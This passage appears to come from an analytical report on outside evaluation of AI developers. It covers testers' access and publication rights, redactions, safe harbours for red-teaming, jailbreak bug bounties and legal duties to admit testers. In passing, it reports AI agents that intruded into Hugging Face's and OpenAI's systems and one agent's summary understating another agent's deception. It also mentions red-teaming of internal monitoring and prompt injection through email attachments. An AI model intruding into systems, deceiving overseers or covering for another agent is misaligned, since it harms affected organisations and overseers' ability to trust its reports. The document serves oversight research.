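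Restricting testers on one decision can undermine their freedom in all the others. For example, testers who choose their own questions and methods but cannot publish may give the developer excellent independent advice, while the public learns nothing from it.

### Six arrangements compared

All six of these arrangements were voluntary on the developer's side.

| Arrangement | Testers and pay | Questions | Evidence and staff | Publication |
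|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's testing before release, as described in 2025 | OpenAI commissioned outside groups and paid some consultants | Testers used their own methods on a particular risk | Early and final versions of the model | Findings from before release required OpenAI's approval |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, February to March 2026 | Four developers joined METR's project; METR took no pay | METR designed the process, in discussion with the companies | Each company's most capable internal models, and non-public facts about their use and monitoring | No company could veto the report, but each approved the release of its own non-public facts |
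| METR and Redwood Research pilot at OpenAI, July to August 2026 | One researcher from each organisation | How well OpenAI's internal monitoring worked | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort | A full report for OpenAI and a broad public summary, which OpenAI could redact |
| Hugging Face investigation, July to August 2026 | Three researchers; no pay, but free use of models | Seven questions, about a period that OpenAI set | About 1,300 records of agents' work, and answers from staff | OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the general scope and terms |
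| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six METR employees | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see, with three exclusions | No veto; Anthropic can redact narrow categories, and METR can object publicly |
| OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 | Four outside organisations | A separate task for each | Selected models and records; in at least two cases, only approved staff | After OpenAI has removed confidential information, on terms that vary |

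The survey answers are the weakest evidence here, because developers described their own conduct by selecting from a list of options. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, selected more generous publication terms than OpenAI, including a commitment to reproduce an outside report without redactions. But it wrote only that it "intended" to share its model with evaluators, and it preferred not to name them, so nobody can check whether they have the right to publish. OpenAI's less flattering answers are more believable because it named the testers and admitted to limits.

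METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was produced under better terms than earlier deals, some of which had required METR to submit reports for the company's approval. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each received a private report and approved what METR could disclose from it. METR then wrote the public version and showed the companies a draft one week before publication, without seeking their approval.

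The same agreement let any company withdraw without public notice at any point before it had approved the use of its information, and METR acknowledges that a company could have done so for any reason. Four companies stayed, but the terms would have allowed a fifth to read an alarming private draft and withdraw without readers knowing, even though that is the company they would most want to hear about. Nothing suggests that this happened.

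The pilot at OpenAI that summer gave testers deeper access but weaker publication rights. Reuters reported in October that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had tested the company's internal monitoring from 21 July to 11 August and found several new vulnerabilities. The public saw only a summary of the 61 pages that OpenAI received. OpenAI said it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes. There was a good reason to publish less, because a detailed account could have helped attackers, but there was less reason to stop the testers from stating independently that OpenAI had removed something from the published version. The testers expected greater openness in future.

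Anthropic's arrangement with METR combines deep access with stronger publication rights, but it covers only one evaluator. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic is building three tiers of evaluator access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, and those in the highest also get access close to an employee's. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, is reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom after the review. A new evaluator may need a trial period, but this one has SecureBio criticising the company that will decide whether to promote it.

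### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to study how its agents behaved when they broke into Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI had planned only one two-day visit, from 29 to 31 July. It invited the investigators back on 5 and 6 August, after they asked how it had put the data together, and again on 15 and 16 August, when it supplied a fuller set of records. The report came out ten days later.

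OpenAI asked the investigators to cover 26 June to 13 July, a longer period than the week Fortune reported, but nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded earlier incidents in training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and planned repairs. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and did not try to confirm it. In their 91-page report, they could therefore establish a good deal about what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI had responded well.

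In the discussion *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* on the online forum LessWrong, one reader objected that the team was far too small and its questions too narrow. Another argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and could decline to invite the same people next time. A third pointed out that OpenAI had let the investigators return twice when the first data proved inadequate.

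The return visits support both sides. A company that wanted to hide the facts could have stopped after two days and left the investigators with incomplete records. OpenAI instead shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and Wijk and colleagues thought the broader data greatly strengthened their report. But OpenAI could have refused, and although the investigators could then have complained about the gap, the terms gave them no way to fill it.

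The investigators also depended on OpenAI for their tools. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so AI agents did much of the analysis. According to the forum discussion, most of these agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the incident. One agent's summary substantially understated another's deception, though the investigators saw no specific evidence that this was deliberate. Readers in the same discussion asked whether the investigators could have used another company's models, which would have been a sensible precaution. The investigators could not question the main model involved, because OpenAI had cut off access to it, even for its own researchers.

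Wijk and colleagues were unusually frank about the pressure they felt. They knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident, and acknowledged that this affected their judgment in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but stood by their claims and conclusions. Even if this account is accurate, it is unclear what the report would have emphasised if they had never expected to work with OpenAI again.

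### Redactions, attestation and approved interviews

Redacting a report means removing material from it before publication, and the damage this does depends on what the company removes. Suppose the outside firm concludes that the email assistant is unsafe because its filter ignores attachments. The company can remove the name of the filter's supplier without misleading anyone. Removing the sentence about attachments would leave readers with a conclusion but no reason for it, and removing the conclusion could lead them to think the assistant is safe.

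Trade secrets make this harder, because a fact that would help a rival may also be evidence of danger. METR's team at Anthropic cannot see three things: customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the design of the network). A new architecture that made a model's reasoning harder to follow would matter to anyone assessing the risk, but it would probably also be among Anthropic's most valuable secrets.

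A right to disclose redactions lets testers tell readers that something is missing. Testers in the OpenAI pilot had no such right. The Frontier Risk Report and the Hugging Face report both open with a statement that the companies removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from omissions noted in the text. The statement works a little like an accountant's opinion, which the accountant can qualify when something is wrong. METR admits that deciding what was important was subjective. Some redactions removed interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not mention these redactions in the report.

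OpenAI limited the Hugging Face report to thirty quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, although the private version contained more than a hundred. Wijk and colleagues paraphrased some of the others in curly brackets, which is better than leaving the passages out and lets readers see where they are relying on the investigators' wording.

METR has the strongest right at Anthropic. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, METR can publicly describe a redaction and dispute the reason for it, as long as it doesn't reveal the secret. This gives Anthropic a reason to redact sparingly, because a public complaint from METR might harm it more than publishing the original sentence would.

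An outside reviewer may see all the evidence and still not judge whether a developer was right to omit some of it. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's own risk report, it knew of non-public evidence that Anthropic had left out. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that METR did not judge whether the omission was appropriate. Readers should therefore check whether an outside reviewer has examined the redactions or only the remaining argument.

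Employees' statements may be mistaken or tell only part of the story. Under OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo Research, Apollo can publish what it learned in conversation with employees only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms ("attests to") it. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes these terms from Apollo's announcement. If OpenAI declines to attest to a statement, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

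An engineer might tell the outside firm that the email assistant's filter was off for most of March. The firm asks the company to attest to this, and the company refuses. The engineer may have had the wrong month, or the company may be embarrassed. Readers can't tell which, but they learn that the firm tried and failed to establish something about the filter. Requiring attestation protects the company from gossip, but it also gives the company a second chance to suppress a fact that an employee has already revealed. The rule works better if the firm can get the filter's records and confirm the dates without asking the company.

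An approved interview list can keep assessors from talking to some employees. OpenAI decides which employees Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to meet people who are not on the list.

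If 3 of 40 engineers know about a serious problem, assessors who interview 10 at random have a 59% chance of meeting at least one of the three. If the company picks the 10, the chance could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The company might well choose the best-informed people, and a random sample would probably waste the assessors' time on engineers who know nothing relevant. But an employee with a complaint is unlikely to raise it if the employer has to join the conversation first.

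Some ways of using staff evidence are less restrictive. For a review of an Anthropic risk report in 2025, METR received internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees, and it tried to mark each conclusion that relied on non-public evidence. In October 2026 METR proposed that developers allow private interviews, publish assessments promptly, and disclose both redactions and limits on access.

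### The September pledge

The main dispute about these terms began in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies and have the right to publish their key findings without editorial control. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on 12 September that his company would follow, and promised evaluators "employee-like access". Days later, OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have editorial independence.

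Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI both still wanted strict control over publications, although Anthropic had apparently become more flexible by 8 October. Anthropic denied that this described all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, while it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI denied wanting approval over the full text of reports, and said its standard practice was to remove confidential information and let evaluators disclose major redactions. Reuters had also seen a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such wording is ordinary in a contract with an office software supplier, but in an evaluator's contract it may cover the main finding.

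On 15 October Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, under which six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues, and compared the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security vendor, was quoted in Global Security Mag as saying that the comparison worked against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners and six people cannot audit a leading AI developer. The arrangement also differs from bank supervision in that Anthropic invited METR, while banks don't choose their examiners.

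A dispute over staff complicated the pledge at OpenAI. Around the beginning of October the company dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak, the main technical contact for the outside investigators, said the company told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR but gave no details, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He added that talking to METR had been his job. Balesni said the company had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and had implied that he leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

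OpenAI denied punishing anyone for raising safety concerns. In a statement quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), it said the three researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also claimed the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. The company has not published its evidence, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. Either way, OpenAI's remaining employees have a new reason to be careful when answering an assessor's questions. More than 200 researchers had signed an open letter calling for protection from retaliation, independent control of findings and broad access.

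OpenAI announced its agreements with the four assessors on 16 November. Apollo will have six people at the company for four months and will publish two reports. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards), and will decide what to prioritise within it. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, so its task is closer to joint engineering than to an independent assessment.

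Critics said this was not what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Korbak called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Mowshowitz said no assessor would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's task was less extensive than METR had proposed. METR had wanted researchers to have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have".

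OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking its important safety claims. OpenAI also said the agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord, the voluntary pact that the leading developers signed in September. The accord calls for independent evaluation but doesn't specify how it should work, so OpenAI could comply with it and still break Altman's promise.

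Both claims can be partly true. An assessor who wants to know whether one training run went wrong may learn more from that run's records than from a year of Slack messages. But "employee-like access" has a fairly plain meaning, and being allowed to speak only to approved colleagues does not seem to fit it. The lack of standards is also a weak excuse, since Anthropic gave METR something close to an employee's access about a month after the pledges, without waiting for standards. The published November terms do not fulfil OpenAI's promise, though later agreements may still do so, since OpenAI called these a first phase.

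A more serious reason for companies' caution is their fear that assessors will carry secrets to a rival. METR works with several competing developers at once. In 2026 it disclosed two security incidents. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. The incidents show that outsiders want to get into an organisation that holds developers' secrets, but they aren't evidence that METR leaks them.

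Some of the proposed precautions would reduce evaluators' independence more than others. According to Reuters, the companies discussed having their own employees watch the embedded teams, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. An observer might discourage staff from talking freely. If the ban applied to whole organisations, each evaluator would depend on a single developer and could not compare practices across companies. Having separate teams within the evaluator would address much of the risk of one developer's confidential information reaching another. In the pilot at OpenAI, the researchers used devices that never left the premises, which protected the company's files without restricting what they could conclude.

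### Does cooperation undermine independence?

The forum critics' objection applies to every arrangement in the table. Set out in full, it runs as follows:

1. Outside assessors need access that only the developer can give.
2. The developer can narrow that access or end it.
3. Assessors know this and want to be invited again.
4. So they have a reason to avoid findings and wording that the developer would resent.
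5. Assessors sometimes act on that reason.
6. Readers cannot tell where they did so.
7. So a report that depends on the developer's cooperation is not independent evidence about the developer.

The first premise holds for unreleased models, training records and the monitoring of employees' AI agents, which are also where outsiders most need help. It does not always hold elsewhere. For example, METR lists evaluations of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen as having had no company involvement.

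OpenAI extended the Hugging Face investigation twice, then in November gave METR a narrower task than METR had asked for. A contract can protect assessors until it expires, but the published terms don't oblige either company to renew. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators understand, explicitly or implicitly, that privileged access "comes at a cost".

METR itself provides the best evidence for the next three premises. Besides offering the silent exit, it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions in the Frontier Risk Report and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. A careful author might drop such claims anyway, but METR attributes these choices at least partly to its need for good relations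 with the companies. Wijk and colleagues admitted something similar about the Hugging Face report.

This pressure did not prevent METR from publishing serious criticism. On 8 May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the automated-research section of Anthropic's risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It found significant problems with the argument and thought that a staff survey Anthropic relied on provided little evidence. Five months later Anthropic gave METR more access than any other evaluator had. A harsh review doesn't always end the relationship, and a developer that wants outsiders to believe its safety claims may even value a reviewer known for severity. But this is one relationship, and METR has ample funds and is hard to replace. A small firm on a probationary contract would take a bigger risk by writing the same review.

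The sixth premise is partly true. Readers of METR's reports know about the pressure because METR told them, and they can read the terms and discount the findings accordingly. But they still cannot see which sentences METR softened. Readers of the summary of the OpenAI pilot know even less.

The conclusion is too strong, because it applies equally to good and bad news. Suppose assessors have an 80% chance of finding a serious flaw if one exists, and never report a flaw that isn't there. A reader who initially thinks there is a 50% chance of a serious flaw should lower that to 17% after a clean report. If the assessors tone down one in five of the flaws they find so much that readers don't notice them, the chance of a flaw after a clean report is 26% instead. A report that describes a serious flaw is as convincing as before, because an assessor who wants to please the developer has no reason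 to invent one.

An assessor might have reasons to exaggerate problems, such as donors who are already worried about AI, but pressure from the developer encourages it to understate them. The vulnerabilities reported from the pilot at OpenAI are therefore credible even though OpenAI could redact the summary. A report of no vulnerabilities, written on the same terms, would need much more supporting evidence.

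## Testing that does not depend on an invitation

Anyone with an ordinary account can attack a released product, choose what to test and publish the results, without needing an invitation that the developer could withdraw. Such a tester won't see unreleased models or internal records, but faces the same filters and bans as a real attacker. The main difficulty is that developers' rules often forbid this kind of testing.

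### What an uninvited tester risks

People who open an account accept the developer's terms of service, which usually prohibit attempts to get round the safeguards. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, examined the policies of seven AI companies and found no clear statement of when a researcher could make such attempts without breaking the rules. A developer could therefore close a researcher's account without explanation, or sue.

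Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts suspended during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They withheld most details to protect the researchers, so outsiders cannot check these cases. In one public case, an artist reported that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem", and the company repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning. Midjourney gave no refunds, so the losses soon reached hundreds of dollars. It also blocked payment cards and email addresses to prevent people from opening new accounts.

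Two American laws could support a lawsuit. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers unauthorised access to a computer, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act covers circumventing technical measures that protect copyrighted work. How either applies to a jailbreak is complicated. But in 2024, when defending itself against a copyright suit, OpenAI argued that The New York Times had in effect hacked its model by researching it.

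The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would not bring charges over good-faith security research. This doesn't stop a company from suing. The policy also may not cover much AI testing, as Ilona Cohen of the bug bounty company HackerOne said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. For example, a researcher who checks whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice to a depressed teenager isn't looking for a security flaw in the usual sense.

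According to Longpre and colleagues, these risks lead researchers to wait for someone else to go first, or to study milder harms than they otherwise would. The evidence comes from informal conversations among people who had done such research and would benefit from better protection. But those conversations left out anyone too worried to start, so they may understate the problem.

Account bans also deter researchers more than criminals. A criminal using a stolen account loses almost nothing if the developer closes it, while a researcher may need their account for years of other work and stands to gain only a publication from the test. The rules can therefore stop researchers from looking for a flaw that criminals are already using.

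### Two kinds of safe harbour

A safe harbour is a promise not to sue, report or ban researchers who test in good faith within stated rules. Longpre and colleagues divide it into a legal part and a technical part.

| | Legal safe harbour | Technical safe harbour |
|---|---|---|
| Main promise | The developer will not sue | The developer will try not to penalise the researcher's account |
| How it works | The developer treats the research as authorised and waives the terms that forbid it | The developer reviews research proposals promptly, hears appeals and restores accounts it closed by mistake |
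| What goes wrong without it | A lawyer's letter may follow publication | A ban may end the research on the second day |

In return, researchers test only the covered systems, avoid other people's data and report flaws promptly. They keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

Longpre and colleagues argue that developers alone should not decide whether a researcher acted in good faith, because a company embarrassed by a finding has a reason to doubt the researcher's motives. They would let researchers justify their conduct in court if necessary.

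A developer cannot exempt researchers from criminal law. In some places, making an image generator produce certain material is illegal, whatever the purpose. A researcher investigating whether a model generates child sexual abuse imagery therefore needs protection granted by the government as well as by the developer.

The technical part is harder to put into practice because attackers can claim to be researchers. The espionage group GTG-1002 told Claude that it worked for security firms. If every such claim prevented a ban, bans would be nearly useless. Longpre and colleagues propose either checking researchers beforehand or reviewing bans afterwards.

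To vet researchers in advance, universities and non-profits would decide who receives research access and would answer for any misuse. Meta has already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. But a developer could still choose only friendly institutions. Testers protected from bans would also need to repeat a finished attack from an ordinary account.

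Reviewing bans afterwards keeps the test realistic but takes work. Suppose a developer bans 1,000 accounts for dangerous requests, ten of which belong to researchers. If all ten appeal, and 5% of the other users falsely claim to be researchers, only about one claim in six will be genuine. Someone would have to examine each claim, perhaps by asking for a research plan written before the ban.

This may not add much to what large developers already do. Anthropic reports that between January and June 2026 it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. The number of overturned bans is about 11% of the number of appeals, which suggests appealing is worthwhile for some users. The totals cover all banned users, so they do not show how researchers fared. Still, a company that handles hundreds of thousands of appeals in six months could probably handle a few thousand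 more from researchers.

### Who has adopted such terms

OpenAI responded to an early draft of the 2024 proposal by extending its safe harbour to academic research on model safety. In July 2024, OpenAI's page on the bounty platform Bugcrowd included a promise to protect research on "model issues" that followed its policy. At that time, Meta and Anthropic had safe harbours only for conventional security research, and each reserved the right to decide who had acted in good faith.

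Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a brief published in February 2025, found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, updated the day after the brief came out, illustrates the problem. Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who, in its "sole determination", make a good-faith effort to follow the policy, but the policy excludes red-teaming and adversarial testing of its models. Anthropic invites people to report jailbreaks by email but makes no promise about their accounts.

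In January 2026 HackerOne launched the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can choose to adopt. A company that adopts it agrees not to sue or report good-faith researchers, even if they bypass its technical protections. The company also exempts them, "on a limited basis", from terms that would interfere with the research. If someone else sues them, the company will help make it known that the research was in good faith.

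This is a substantial legal safe harbour, and it covers unintended behaviour as well as security flaws. But it contains no promise to keep accounts open. A researcher could argue that a company can't reasonably ban someone under terms it has waived, but an automatic system might still ban them, and the statement provides no way to appeal. The announcement didn't name any company that had adopted it. Anthropic is a HackerOne customer, but that doesn't mean it offers this protection.

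### What bug bounties allow

A bug bounty protects researchers who stay within its scope and pays them for what they find. The developer still decides what to reward and, often, who may take part. In March 2026 OpenAI opened a public bounty for safety problems, and in July it turned an earlier bounty for biological risks into an ongoing private programme. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) is also private and ongoing.

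| Programme | Who may enter | What it covers | Highest reward | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's public safety bounty | Open to the public | Hijacked AI agents, leaks of OpenAI's secrets, ways round account bans; not jailbreaks | Not given in the announcement | No terms in the announcement |
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Accepted applicants | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biosafety challenge | $50,000 | Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement |
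| Anthropic's model safety bounty | Accepted applicants | Universal jailbreaks that get past its filters on a set of biological questions | $35,000 | Participants may reveal only that the programme exists and that they took part |

These programmes give participants less freedom to discuss their findings when the subject is more dangerous. There is a good reason for this, because nobody should publish a working method for getting weapons advice. But Anthropic's participants also need permission to discuss jailbreaks that the company has already fixed, and they cannot describe the filters or models they tested. If a hundred of them thought the filters were weak but none found a universal jailbreak, the public would not hear their opinion.

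The public programme has gaps too. OpenAI accepts attacks that hijack a user's agent only if they work at least half the time. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent, which worked about half the time, would have been borderline, and one that worked 10% of the time would not qualify. OpenAI presumably wants reports that its staff can reproduce, but an attacker who can email hundreds of people doesn't need an attack to work that often.

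On the other hand, OpenAI pays for reports of ways to evade account restrictions and bans. These reports could provide evidence on how easily banned attackers return, which AISI could not test because the bans were switched off. The evidence would be more useful if OpenAI published how many people tried, how long they took and how many succeeded.

Developers also need a way to judge how serious a reported jailbreak is. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended two models after the US government claimed to know of a jailbreak. Anthropic objected that it had received only verbal evidence of a possible narrow jailbreak, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. When Anthropic redeployed one of the models, Claude Fable 5, it opened a HackerOne channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks and published a draft scale for rating their severity.

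The draft has five levels, from 0 to 4. Reviewers consider how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily attackers could find it. They can raise the resulting level but not lower it. A jailbreak that helps a model find a flaw nobody knows about may score highly, but it would score zero if any ordinary scanner could find the flaw.

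A technique that is already public gets the highest score for discoverability, while one that a trusted reporter keeps secret may get the lowest. This makes sense for measuring immediate danger, but it means that publication can raise a jailbreak's rating even though the safeguard is no weaker than before. A developer that ignored a private report for six months could then blame the problem on the researcher's publication. To avoid this, the developer could publish the ratings from before and after publication, and the date it received the report.

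### Getting a report to everyone affected

A flaw found in one model often affects others. As noted above, Google released models with a weakness that researchers had already reported to OpenAI. In a 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and many co-authors called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes with legal safe harbours, and a shared way to pass reports to everyone affected.

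*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Only three of the systems accepted anonymous reports, while nine allowed public disclosure and eight shared information with other organisations. Their forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Many of the AI researchers consulted did not know where to send a report.

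Even someone who knows the companies well could report a flaw through the wrong channel. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its policy for technical vulnerabilities and directs people elsewhere to report them. Its public safety bounty also excludes them. Anthropic asks anyone who finds a flaw affecting several companies to report it to each one separately.

FLARE-AI is a form designed to replace this repeated work. Reporters answer a few questions about the kind of flaw, see only the fields that apply, and can send the result to several developers, incident databases and coordinating bodies at once. They can also download the report and send it themselves. Only six fields are compulsory, a compromise between reporters, who wanted a short form, and developers, who wanted to know the exact model, the version and whether the reporter had used the developer's website or another company's product.

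Suppose a researcher finds that five companies' email assistants obey instructions hidden in attachments. If one shared form sent the report to all five, they could start fixing the flaw the same day. But more people would know about the flaw before anyone had fixed it, so one careless recipient could expose the customers of the other four. A shared form also can't make any of the companies reply.

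### Public exercises and an unpublished report

Governments can organise tests that are open to people with no connection to a developer. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* describes three such exercises held in 2024 by the non-profit Humane Intelligence and public bodies. Any adult living in the United States could apply to join the first, which was run with the American standards institute NIST. The 457 people who enrolled tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel assistant make mistakes and a film guide reveal spoilers.

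The organisers then chose a smaller red team from the 30 highest scorers and brought it to CAMLIS, a security conference in Virginia, that October. The third exercise, with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, looked for cultural bias in nine countries and languages. Testers from nine countries can recognise insults and stereotypes that a developer's own staff might miss. But none of the exercises closely imitated a particular attacker, and one of the harms they tested for, revealing a spoiler for a television series, was minor.

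The paper argues that exercises like these let the public help set the agenda for AI testing, but it gives few results. The Virginia exercise still needed companies to cooperate. The red team attacked products that four companies had submitted, so a company that expected to do badly could have stayed away.

That exercise reportedly found 139 new ways past the systems' safeguards. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which draws on a WIRED investigation, names Meta's Llama among the targets. The participants also tried out NIST's own list of AI risks and found some of its categories too vague to use. NIST never published their report.

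There is good evidence that the report went unpublished, because a participant confirmed it first-hand in a blog post, *unofficial publication (2025)*. The reason is less certain. Several unnamed people told WIRED that officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, and a former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had already been very difficult under President Biden. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

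The result doesn't seem to have depended on any developer's veto. In a public exercise, testers may avoid editing by a company but still be subject to editing by a government. Publication is possible, however, and CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports on a later contest held with the security company Gray Swan and others. Organisers could reduce the risk of a government withholding the report by agreeing beforehand that participants may publish it after a fixed period, even if the government has not released it.

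### Duties to admit testers

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) made the case for protection to policymakers, pointing out that Congress encourages companies to protect security research but not AI safety research. But a safe harbour only protects people who test systems they can already access. Testers who need unreleased models or internal records must have either the developer's agreement or a legal right to access them.

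| Arrangement | Who may test | Access | From when | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The European Commission's AI Office, or independent experts it appoints | The model, through an interface or other technical means, including source code | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
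| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Qualified outside evaluators, whom the developer selects | Includes the version with the fewest safeguards and the model's chain of thought, where available | Published July 2025, for companies that sign | No separate fine, but signatories rely on the code to show that they comply with the Act |
| White House Accord | Independent evaluators | Not specified | Signed September 2026 | No legal penalty |

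Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office investigate a model when the developer's documents are not enough to check compliance, or when the Office suspects a serious risk on an EU-wide scale. It does not provide for routine testing before release, and it gives a university researcher who finds a flaw no right to demand access. The Act separately requires developers of the most powerful models to carry out and document adversarial testing, but they can do that themselves.

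The code offers outside testers more. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to having outside evaluators test their riskiest models before release. They can skip this testing if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched early enough and found nobody qualified. After release, they must give an adequate number of evaluators free access.

Signatories also promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against those evaluators for testing or publishing. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse private data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days. The promise covers both parts of a safe harbour, but only for evaluators the company has accepted, not for everyone with an account. Meta declined to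 sign the code in 2025.

### Would compulsion solve the problem?

These laws suggest penalizing developers that refuse or restrict tests. A developer turns testers away when it expects to lose more by admitting them than by refusing, so a large enough penalty leads it to let them in. Once testers have the right to enter, they can test the system thoroughly whether or not the developer wants them there.

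Some evidence supports moving beyond voluntary promises. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores AI companies on how much they disclose about their models and practices. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. New criteria and a different set of companies may explain part of the fall, but Wan and colleagues also found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to disclose. A legal duty to disclose would make it harder for companies to do this.

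Penalties can also be large enough to matter. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, a fine of 3% would be €600 million. The developer might still prefer to pay if a test threatened to delay a launch worth €1 billion, but the Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market. A developer that wanted to keep selling there would probably allow the test.

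The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that testers with a right of access will get what they need. OpenAI chose to help AISI, but a developer acting under compulsion could provide a working connection to the model, 40,000 pages of records and an engineer who answers only what the testers ask. Requiring a company by law to produce its records of filter failures is much easier than making an engineer mention a problem that the testers don't know to ask about.

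Skilled help is hard to compel for the same reason. An order can specify ten hours of an engineer's time, but the company may send someone who joined last month. Millennium Challenge showed that even formal authority over everyone involved doesn't guarantee a fair test.

The best reply is that compulsion should be judged against the cooperation testers receive now, which is often limited too. OpenAI cooperated with Apollo voluntarily but still chose which employees Apollo could interview. METR softened some of its wording partly to stay on good terms with the companies. Testers have less reason to soften a report if they can return next year whatever it contains. If a developer declines an invitation, the public may never know, whereas refusing a legal demand creates a record and may lead to a fine.

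The law can also make evasion riskier, even for developers who don't want to cooperate. The AI Act allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission's requests for information, which gives a company's lawyers a reason to check what its engineers say. A compulsory test can still include joint work, as Europe's bank tests do, but a regulator that punished every flaw it found would give employees a strong reason to stay quiet.

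This reply shows that compelling access is worthwhile, but it does not fully support the original argument. A duty can prevent a refusal and shorten delays, but it cannot by itself prevent dilution, because a company can obey an order for "access" while giving testers very little. A better order would specify the model version, the records, the number of weeks and the kinds of staff testers may question, and would protect employees who answer candidly. The regulator would also need experts who could recognise an incomplete answer.

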